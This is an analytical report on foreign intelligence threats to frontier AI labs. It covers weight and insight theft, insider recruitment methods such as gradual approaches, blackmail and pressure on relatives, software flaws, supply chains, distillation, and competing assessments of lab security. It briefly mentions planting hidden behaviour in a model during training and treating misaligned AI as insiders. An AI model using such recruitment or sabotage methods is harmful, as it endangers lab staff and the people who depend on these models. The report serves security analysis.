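# How exposed frontier AI labs are to foreign intelligence services

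## What a frontier AI lab holds, who wants it, and the ways in

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The usual examples, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned. Governments take a close interest in these companies, partly because a model that writes good software can also find weak points in another country's computer systems. So do foreign intelligence services, which gather secrets abroad through agents, hacking or interception. The labs expect this attention. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

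Former employees, officials and security researchers disagree about how much such precautions achieve. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people who say that China "has" a lab's secrets can mean either that it could take them or that it already has taken them.

### What a lab holds

Most writing on lab security starts with model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying to train it. To do so, the thief needs suitable computers and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fit into), which an expert may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's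 Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for designing a model's architecture, cleaning its training data, improving it after the main training run or serving it to customers cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), so a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips could make up part of the shortage with stolen know-how.

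Insights are also harder to secure. A weights file takes up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some fit into a few sentences. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an overheard phone call could leak even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

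AI labs also hold information about their plans and their dealings with governments. Prosecutors allege that an engineer hid a recorder where executives discussed research, product plans and business opportunities (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). Advance knowledge of a government decision can be as valuable as a product plan. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A foreign government with a week's notice could have warned companies that relied on the models. A China-aligned group has also posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' logins, according to the security firm Proofpoint (Stan,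 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*).

Labs hold models that the public has not seen, or has seen only in part. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that unreleased models matter more than public ones because they include systems that speed up AI research. It also gives sabotage as a motive, since someone who could tamper with a model during training might plant hidden behaviour in it, and the US military or a power company might later depend on that model.

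A lab whose model is good at hacking also holds secret knowledge of the flaws the model has found. The most valuable are zero-days, software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A stolen list of zero-days stays useful until the makers learn of the flaws and fix them. Weaknesses in encryption are similarly valuable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The finding affected no system in use. However, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software that can break certain encryption standards protecting financial systems, communications and national security information.

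### Who wants it

Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He wrote as a defender and did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. But an intelligence chief who sees a foreign product as a danger to his country's infrastructure has an obvious reason to want to know how it works. China is not the only state of concern. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family.

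Other people steal from technology companies for other reasons. Criminals want money and will usually move on if breaking in would cost more than they could get for what they stole. A commercial rival wants a better product sooner. A leaker wants the material to be public and may have no buyer. By RAND's count, leaks have already put one or perhaps two leading models permanently out of their makers' control; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Once a file has leaked, an intelligence service can download it without recruiting anyone.

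An intelligence service differs from other attackers partly in its budget. It doesn't need to make a profit on any single operation, and it can reuse its hacking tools and infrastructure, so each additional attack costs far less than building the capability did. It can also seek things that have no market price, such as a warning of what another government is about to do.

Rivals and states are harder to tell apart, and US law distinguishes them by whom the thief meant to benefit. The Economic Espionage Act creates two crimes, which *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) compares. Theft of trade secrets means taking a company's secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, knowing or intending that the owner will suffer, and carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage means taking it knowing or intending that a foreign power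 will benefit, and carries up to fifteen.

An engineer who copies files on the way to a job with a competitor may therefore have committed theft but not espionage. That does not change just because the competitor is foreign, but it might if the competitor has ties to a government. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, treats a company as a "foreign instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. A state laboratory plainly qualifies, but a privately owned start-up in Beijing may not.

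A conviction for economic espionage doesn't necessarily show that the person worked for a foreign intelligence service. The court recommends its jury instruction for cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsors or coordinates. But the elements of the crime concern benefit to a foreign government, and an employee could try to please a government that had asked for nothing. Proving that someone was a service's agent requires evidence of a relationship, such as instructions or payment.

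### The ways in

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for stealing insights. Most of the methods that suit a service wanting to stay unnoticed use one of three routes: people with access, software flaws, or the suppliers and customers a lab lets in as part of its business.

An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it, willingly or under pressure, against the organisation. Some start out as honest employees and later give in to a bribe or a threat. Others join intending to misuse their access, a method RAND calls "candidate placement". Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) described both spies who pose as employees and employees whom authoritarian home countries push into spying. Anthropic says in its stock market filing, which Constantin quotes, that it has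 encountered "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them. A false name does not identify a sponsor, because a fraudster who only wants a salary also has reason to use one.

An outside attacker can look for a flaw in software the lab runs. Often the vendor has already issued a fix that the lab hasn't installed. Zero-days are worse because no fix exists yet, so prompt updating gives no protection against them. A single flaw may give the attacker access only to an ordinary laptop, and reaching the weights then requires further steps, such as using a stolen password or exploiting a badly configured server. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed about everyday hacking of this kind, but they differed a good deal over how feasible it is for an attacker to have many zero-days ready for use, rather than finding them one at a time.

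Foreign intelligence services can also reach a lab through its suppliers, since every lab depends on other companies' equipment, services and code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, notes in Situational Awareness (2024) that intelligence agencies have slipped malicious code into updates of software used by leading technology companies and the US government, so the victims installed it themselves as routine maintenance.

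Customers can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in or obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this to its Claude models. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax, as The Next Web reported. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of the same practice in September. These accusations concern AI companies and do not establish that an intelligence service took part. Distillation captures only what a model shows its users and does not reveal the lab's code, plans or unreleased models.

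Anyone who gets in by one of these routes must usually still move data out of the organisation without permission, which is called exfiltration. The difficulty depends on the data. A company that monitors its network may notice terabytes of weights leaving it. Documents are easier to move. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors allege the OpenAI engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. An idea that an employee carries out in their head may leave no trace.

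### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about foreign spying on the labs often slide between four claims:

1. A foreign state could get in.
2. A foreign state has an agent inside.
3. Secrets have left.
4. The state gained from them.

A lab's defences can be too weak to keep out a state even if no spy has ever entered. RAND grades defences from SL1 to SL5, and each security level should stop attackers of a matching strength, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states' top-priority operations at SL5. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official whom Mehta quotes, says that OpenAI and Anthropic do not fully reach SL3, the level for criminal syndicates and insiders. If Rosen is right, that strongly supports the claim that a capable state could get in, though it is no evidence that any particular employee works for one.

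A lab can lose secrets without an agent inside it. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. A conviction for attempted economic espionage does not prove that a real secret got out, because a jury can convict a defendant who reasonably believed the material was a trade secret, even if it never was.

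A state gains little from a stolen training recipe unless it has the chips, data and engineers to follow it, and if it does, it might soon have worked out the recipe itself.

The absence of publicly known breaches is weak evidence that a lab is secure. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, a lab with a clean public record might be secure, or might have lost a great deal without anyone outside hearing of it. But the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the experts' claim, and the possibility of an unreported theft doesn't prove that one happened.

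Anyone who calls the labs an "open book" to foreign intelligence is making all four claims at once. If they mean the phrase literally, they need evidence for each claim, including that an agent is present and that the state that sent the agent benefited.

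## The main views on how exposed the labs are

People who write about spying on the labs mostly hold one of four views: that foreign services are already inside, that the labs can defend themselves if the government helps, that nobody has shown that a lab has been penetrated, or that no company can keep out a determined state. The views overlap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives arguments for three of them in a single chapter, and Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, has made remarks that support two seemingly opposite views. Each view rests on several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

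### Foreign services are already inside

In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner set out much of the case that the labs are highly exposed. He wrote that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing China the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He worried mainly about algorithmic insights. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks and almost no separation between teams' work. Staff also stored material on outside companies' online services, which he thought easy to hack. He added that they gossiped at parties and that anyone could look through the office windows.

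A Chinese company could also obtain secrets without spying, by openly hiring someone who knew them. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper describing Google's Gemini model and offered them very senior jobs.

A later incident supports his point about outside services. Anthropic and OpenAI both do much of their work on Slack, a messaging service. In October 2026, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software. The testers meant no harm, but nothing suggests that a foreign intelligence service would have found the same flaws harder to use.

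Aschenbrenner also predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right. The makers of a good Chinese model might have used stolen work, but they might equally have relied on their own research, published papers, new staff or distillation.

Most of the chapter is about how easy theft would be, and Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know of an agent inside a lab. The outright claim that the labs have been penetrated comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes. Andreessen's "own assumption" was that the labs "are fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. His only evidence was the weakness of their security, which he compared to Swiss cheese. He suggested that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices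 into laptops.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs during an investigation they coordinated with the State Department. They told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and that some people used laptops to run experiments on AI models without proper supervision. To protect their sources, the brothers wouldn't say which lab had which problem.

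Edouard Harris went further and said that what the United States develops "is just being stolen on a routine basis". He gave the newspaper no example. An insider can see a colleague working in a café, but to know that theft is routine, someone must have seen thefts or their results. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not represent the views of the US government and was one of many sources it might consult. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

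Edouard Harris also passed on a story from an insider. A security official at one lab had told an AI worker that the lab wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The brothers found this baffling, since a state-backed thief has little reason to show off what it stole. They are right that the official was too confident, but the reasoning has some merit. If Chinese developers had obtained the full recipe for a leading model and had the chips to follow it, they would probably have built something comparable before long. The absence of such a model is therefore some evidence against a large theft, but almost none against a small or recent one.

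In April 2025 Gladstone published another report. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes its finding that lab security had improved somewhat in a year but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". Former insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of security. The report supports the claim that a state could break into the labs, but provides little evidence about whether any state has done so.

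Coxon made the most specific claim about spies. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In October he said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies were in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that China was capable of hacking US AI companies and stealing their technology, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) describes Coxon as a former researcher at both companies. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which a former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher". A researcher sees who can open which files, how colleagues behave and how seriously managers take security, but would not normally see the security team's files on suspected employees or warnings from the FBI. Coxon had also spent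 only four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

Coxon has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, which would hardly gain from a spy scandal. But his figure is an informed guess, and the number of employees could account for much of it, since a tiny chance for each person adds up. News of the arrest described in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI* (Goswami, 2026) broke about a week after the newspaper published his figure. The accusation makes an agent inside a lab more plausible, though it has no bearing on whether China has one.

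At its strongest, the view combines four premises:

1. Many people at each lab know valuable secrets, and the labs vet and watch them too loosely to catch an agent.
2. China's intelligence services, and several others, are good at recruiting insiders and at breaking into technology companies.
3. They already want the labs' secrets badly enough to use those skills.
4. Successful thefts mostly stay secret, so a lack of public cases proves little.

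If all four are true, at least one service has probably succeeded at one or more labs. But "penetrated" covers a wide range, and Coxon would be right even if the only source were a junior employee passing on office gossip. Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads would require lasting access to the systems where the labs keep their code, and nobody has offered evidence for anything on that scale.

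### The labs can defend themselves if the government helps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that the spying is under way but, unlike Andreessen, says only that it might be succeeding. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, in March 2025, he said he was sure that people were trying to steal the labs' secrets, some of which are a few lines of code, and he asked the US government for more help.

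War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites Amodei's concern about Chinese industrial espionage and calls the situation "an active siege". It raises the possibility that China could develop advanced AGI before the United States, either largely on its own or with the help of espionage and sabotage, and so gain lasting military and economic superiority. It also describes Russia's intelligence services as capable of theft. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief focuses on a more immediate danger. The Chinese military already uses American open-source models and would probably use stolen models too, for instance to find zero-days or write malware that evades detection.

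Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2, a little above the rate in RAND's study of insights. Stealing two years of secrets would then be equivalent to having ten times more computing power, and stealing four years of them to having a hundred times more. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He was less concerned about stolen weights at the time, because he thought GPT-4 would not do much for China without the methods used to build it. He most feared the theft of a future model able to do AI research by itself, since a country that was well behind could use it immediately to catch up.

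Although alarmed, Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be defended. Many people may know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but he guessed that only dozens at a given lab need the details that make it work, and a company can vet and monitor dozens of people closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret mathematical strategies. People had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep it. The comparison shows that a private company can keep secrets small enough to carry in one's head, but not that it could keep them from an intelligence service, which can threaten an employee's family as well as offer money.

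His historical example has a similar limit. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite wrongly. With no American result to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which set it back badly. But withholding the result mattered this much only because the Germans made a mistake of their own, and the later American bomb project still lost designs to Soviet agents such as Klaus Fuchs, even with the army in charge of its security.

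The labs have taken some of the steps that Aschenbrenner found missing. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance". In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Constantin reports that OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. It says it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for insider risk. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

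These changes make Aschenbrenner's 2024 description at least partly out of date. They are weaker evidence that the labs could now catch a professional spy, since a company can hire a retired intelligence officer long before its systems improve. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which vetting before hiring won't prevent.

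Aschenbrenner did not expect companies to manage alone either. He thought they could resist ordinary economic espionage by copying the security practices of hedge funds or the way Google protects customer data. Against a full Chinese effort, he wanted data centres that were disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material, and several people would have to approve code before anyone could run it. The computers that serve models to customers would need the same protection as those used for training, because they also hold the weights. He thought only the government has the legal powers and experience to do all this. It can vet people intensively and threaten them with prison if they leak.

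Such measures could slow the labs so much that the United States would lose its lead anyway. Aschenbrenner answered that a 10% slowdown hurts a lab that accepts it alone, but does the country little harm if every lab accepts it. If rivals would otherwise steal everything, the country is better off with secret research at 90% of full speed. This reasoning holds only if theft would otherwise be close to total. If rivals are stealing a tenth of the secrets, or can't use most of what they take, a 10% slowdown could reduce the lead more than the added secrecy protects it. Still, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind, companies might want to be compelled to adopt measures that none of them would adopt first.

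The view's premises are these:

5. Foreign services are already trying to steal from the labs, and they would gain a great deal by succeeding.
6. Few enough people need the details of any one breakthrough that a lab can vet and watch them all.
7. Foreign services have not yet made their greatest effort, so the labs have time to improve.
8. The government can supply the protection that companies lack, and will do so soon enough.

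Premise 7 may be the most fragile. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that China's leaders probably didn't yet believe in AGI and so weren't investing in the most extreme methods, which he called the "saving grace." The head of China's Ministry of State Security has since written about American models by name, so he is clearly paying attention to them, though he may not believe in AGI either.

### Nobody has shown that spies are inside

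William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), both take Chinese spying seriously; Hannas co-wrote *Chinese Industrial Espionage*. In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), they discuss two stories that had caused alarm: a report that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and claims linking local opposition to US data centres with Chinese influence campaigns. They write that the two stories do not amount to evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign, and that any response must rest on evidence. Their subject is chips and data centres, so they don't dispute that the labs have spies. But the first view has trouble meeting the standard they propose.

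The claim that there are Chinese agents at OpenAI and Anthropic rests on an investor's assumption, interviews with insiders whom Gladstone won't name, and one researcher's estimate. Writers also borrow from each other. War on the Rocks calls the labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", a phrase that Andreessen used and Aschenbrenner reprinted, and then turns to Gladstone's 2025 report. Someone who reads all these texts may think that several independent witnesses agree, when much of the agreement comes from the same two or three people.

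Sceptics also question the motives behind the alarm. Coxon himself told Axios that inside Anthropic it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this can help people justify pushing ahead. Labs can cite the Chinese threat to argue for building faster or to seek public money or protection, and security consultants have services to sell. Coxon can consistently believe both that China has spies in the labs and that his former colleagues use China as an excuse to race. Racing also gives a lab little lead over China if spies are sending its results to Beijing.

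Warnings about the labs' exposure can be true even if the people giving them have a motive, and not all of those people want AI development to go faster. Edouard Harris rejected the argument that security must wait because "the Chinese will catch up". He argued that a country whose work is being stolen has no lead to protect. Aschenbrenner asked the labs to accept a slowdown. Both men's advice would inconvenience the companies, whether or not their evidence is convincing.

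A separate complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that strict security measures harm foreign staff. Aschenbrenner's programme includes regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave a job. On paper such rules apply to everyone, but a security officer who suspects China will look first at employees with Chinese passports or relatives in China. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions for economic espionage and related offences, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. A lab that drives away honest researchers also loses their work, and they may join a competitor abroad.

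The sceptics' case therefore needs three premises:

9. Nobody has publicly proved that a foreign intelligence service has, or has had, an agent inside a frontier lab.
10. Many of the people who raise the alarm gain from it or use it to support another cause.
11. Acting on suspicion does real harm to foreign staff and to the labs that rely on them, and this harm is more certain than the benefit.

Premise 9 can be true even if the labs are full of spies. It is a good reason to distrust any confident estimate, including a low one. But it doesn't justify a security chief doing nothing, because a company that waits for proof of theft before protecting itself will have waited too long.

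### No company can keep out a state that makes it a top priority

The bleakest view rests on an estimate that an unnamed security expert gave Aschenbrenner. The expert thought that even if the labs ran a crash security programme of their own, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI model if that were its first priority. In the expert's view, the United States would need something close to a government project to bring the chance of theft below 10%.

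Aschenbrenner's list of what states and lesser attackers have already done makes this plausible. They have broken into iPhones knowing only the phone number, without the owner clicking on anything. They have got malicious software into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no connection to the internet. State hackers keep stealing emails from Microsoft, which has far more security staff than any start-up. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that criminal gangs have reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

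On RAND's scale, only defences at SL5 should be able to stop this kind of attack. Google DeepMind has a comparable scale, from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner says only level 4 would give a company "even a shot" at resisting a priority effort by the most capable states. In 2024 DeepMind placed itself at level 0, and Aschenbrenner thought its security might be the best of any lab.

Government protection might not be enough either. Aschenbrenner's list also includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. His expert thought a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%, but an 8% chance of losing a model that could decide a war would still worry most defence planners.

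Some people who expect theft argue that the United States can let its secrets leak and still stay ahead by moving faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner objects that China may be able to build data centres and power stations faster, in which case it would pull ahead if both countries had equally good models. He also thinks the size of the lead matters, because developers who are a year or two ahead could pause to make a dangerous model safe, but with a lead of only a month or two they would have to rush.

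Labs and governments could plan for theft more cautiously. Before training a model, a lab could ask whether it would accept a hostile government having a copy, and hold off if the answer is no. Officials could stop counting on a restricted release to keep a dangerous ability scarce. Security would still matter, because defences that fail against China's best effort can still stop criminals and weaker states. They can also delay China, and weights are worth much less if they arrive a year late.

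The view depends on three further premises:

12. A highly capable state has more ways into a company than the company can close.
13. At least one such state will make a frontier lab a top priority while the lab's secrets are still valuable.
14. Labs and governments will decide better if they assume theft than if they count on preventing it.

Premise 12 is the easiest to believe, and premise 13 is the most important. An intelligence service can have only a few top priorities, and an operation at that level costs money, exposes agents and uses up software flaws that the service might need elsewhere. A state that expects to catch up on its own within months may decide that a lab isn't worth such an operation.

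### Where the views part

The deepest disagreement about recruitment is over how often intelligence services succeed in recruiting people at technology companies, and how often those recruits are caught. Coxon's estimate requires China to have placed or turned at least one person at each of two companies. Anthropic's managers are betting that vetting and monitoring will catch such people, or at least limit what they can take.

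Software flaws matter most to those who expect theft whatever the labs do, because a state with a good stock of zero-days can break in without recruiting anyone. Their opponents can accept that intruders will get in somewhere, but dispute that an intruder who reads a lab's messages can also reach its model weights if the lab keeps those on separate, well-guarded machines.

The accounts of the labs' defences partly describe different years. Aschenbrenner's account and Gladstone's first interviews date from 2024, and Gladstone's second report dates from 2025. Several of the hires and office changes came later. Recent tests by outsiders would be better evidence of present defences than either the old complaints or the companies' new assurances.

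Someone could accept every claim about foreign penetration of the labs and still not be alarmed, if they think a thief would gain little. If methods go out of date in months, or are useless without chips that China can't get, a spy inside a lab would cause little more than embarrassment. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a few years of secrets are worth a hundredfold increase in computing power, even one well-placed agent could help China more than the export controls hurt it.

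People who hold these views disagree most about how to treat foreign staff. Those who think spies are already inside the labs see closer vetting as a small burden, while those who think nobody has shown this consider it unjust. People who expect theft whatever the labs do have the least reason to want closer vetting, since a state that can't recruit an employee may still be able to hack the servers.

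## How staff can be recruited or pressured, and how likely that is

Outsiders rarely see a foreign intelligence service recruit a lab employee or get its own person hired. Apart from the court cases against engineers at OpenAI and Google, most public evidence consists of the labs' warnings to their staff and investors. US government agencies have dealt with the same problem for much longer, and some of their failures are well documented.

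### How a service gains an insider

Recruitment is usually slow. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues. AI researchers may find these signs hard to use, because friends in the field and recruiters from rival companies also ask what people are working on.

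The first request is often harmless, such as a paid talk about published research, and the next goes a little further. Once an employee has taken money for something the employer would object to, the recruiter can threaten to reveal the payment unless the employee keeps cooperating.

OpenAI warns employees that someone may offer them money for trade secrets, according to *Presse* (2026), a summary by the German news agency dpa-AFX of a Wall Street Journal report from October. High pay gives the labs some protection. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, received about $1.4 million in cash, diamonds and bank deposits over two decades, and a senior AI researcher can now earn that in a year. But a well-paid person can still have gambling debts, and contractors and office staff earn far less. dpa-AFX also reports that OpenAI advises employees to leave nothing on whiteboards in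 case someone has recruited the cleaners to spy.

Some spies act out of conviction and want little or no money. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuba because she opposed American policy in Latin America. An AI researcher might come to believe that no single country should control the most capable models, and a recruiter could encourage that belief. No foreign service is publicly known to have approached lab staff in this way.

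No public case shows a foreign intelligence service exploiting a grievance at a lab, but grievances are common. Employees are passed over for promotion or lose arguments about safety, and a few, like Jacob Coxon, resign in public. Someone who has gone to the press is of little use to an intelligence service, which wants a source who stays in the job and attracts no attention. A colleague who has the same complaint but keeps quiet would be a better prospect, and the security team is less likely to know about them.

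Pressure through relatives abroad can work even on an employee who has no debts, grievances or political sympathies. Officials in the home country might visit the employee's parents or threaten a brother's business, then ask for a small favour. The employee may not dare to tell the lab, which can't protect people in another country. Anthropic's warning to investors about pressure on its staff, as Constantin reports it, doesn't mention relatives or an actual case. Public reporting on the labs doesn't describe a case either, though people who give in and people who resist both have reason to keep quiet.

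Sexual and romantic approaches have had the most publicity. OpenAI has covered them in some of its staff training, and employees of other large AI companies hear similar warnings, according to dpa-AFX. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a case from OpenAI's briefings. Russian operatives sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later tried other women and men, to find out who was vulnerable. Since this example involves diplomats rather than AI staff, OpenAI may have no such case of its own, or may have one it doesn't want to discuss.

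A foreign intelligence service could get information from a lab's researchers by recruiting someone close to them, such as a partner. The researchers might give away a good deal at home without ever knowing that they were a source.

A service can also send someone to apply for a job. Anthropic's 2026 share-sale filing, which Constantin quotes, reported applicants using false identities, and they may have included such people. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, notes that much of the filing's language about China is of this kind. The report of false applicants deserves more weight than a warning about what could happen, because it describes something that already has. But the quoted passage does not name a state or say that Anthropic hired any of the applicants.

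North Korea is one possible source of such applicants. It has placed many remote IT workers in American companies under false names, mainly to earn wages for the state. A false identity suits that kind of job better than a senior research post, because leading AI researchers have published papers and have former supervisors and colleagues whom a lab can call. An intelligence service that wanted a researcher inside a lab would do better to recruit a real one before that person applied.

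Impersonating an employee is easier than getting hired as one. Stan reported that hackers posed as an Anthropic employee to steal policy experts' logins. Those targets were outside the lab, but the same trick can work on a lab's own staff, who may give a document to a supposed colleague without meaning any harm.

According to figures that Ma cites, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Hiring on this scale is some evidence that the companies have seen attempts to recruit or pressure their staff, or expect them. It doesn't show how many employees have been approached or how many have agreed to cooperate.

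### What vetting missed at US agencies

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should treat the AI models they use as possible insiders. For comparison, the memo lists six people who misused authorised access. Five worked for the US government or its contractors and had access to classified information, and the sixth was a network engineer for the city of San Francisco. The memo also notes that some human insiders hid their activities for decades.

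Only two of the six, Hanssen and Montes, spied for a foreign state. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning passed secret files to journalists or to WikiLeaks. Harold Martin, a contractor, hoarded secret material at home and in his car, and the San Francisco engineer, Terry Childs, refused to give up control of part of the city's network. Pistillo and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how often vetting fails. They write that the US government has dealt with human insiders "successfully". That may be true of most insiders, but a spy like Hanssen can do enormous damage even if the government stops nearly everyone else.

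Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first offered secrets to Moscow in 1979, so no background check at hiring could have found espionage. The FBI identified him only after obtaining material from the Russian side. Montes, by contrast, was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and its vetting missed this. A colleague reported his suspicions about her in 1996, but she admitted nothing when a security officer interviewed her, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001.

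A private company would probably do worse against agents like these. Someone who applies for a US security clearance must disclose finances and foreign contacts, and can go to prison for lying about them. Investigators interview acquaintances and check government records that no employer can see. Pistillo and colleagues list other measures US agencies use, including continuous vetting, monitoring of activity on classified networks and early intervention with employees who seem to be heading for trouble. A lab can copy much of this, but it has no sources inside Russian or Chinese intelligence, so it would depend on the FBI to warn it about someone like Hanssen.

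Labs have some advantages over the agencies. They employ far fewer people than hold US government security clearances, and they can move someone off a sensitive project without proving anything in court. But they have less time. Montes was arrested sixteen years after she was hired, while a secret training method may be out of date within a year or two. A lab would have to catch a spy within months to protect much of what the spy was sent to get.

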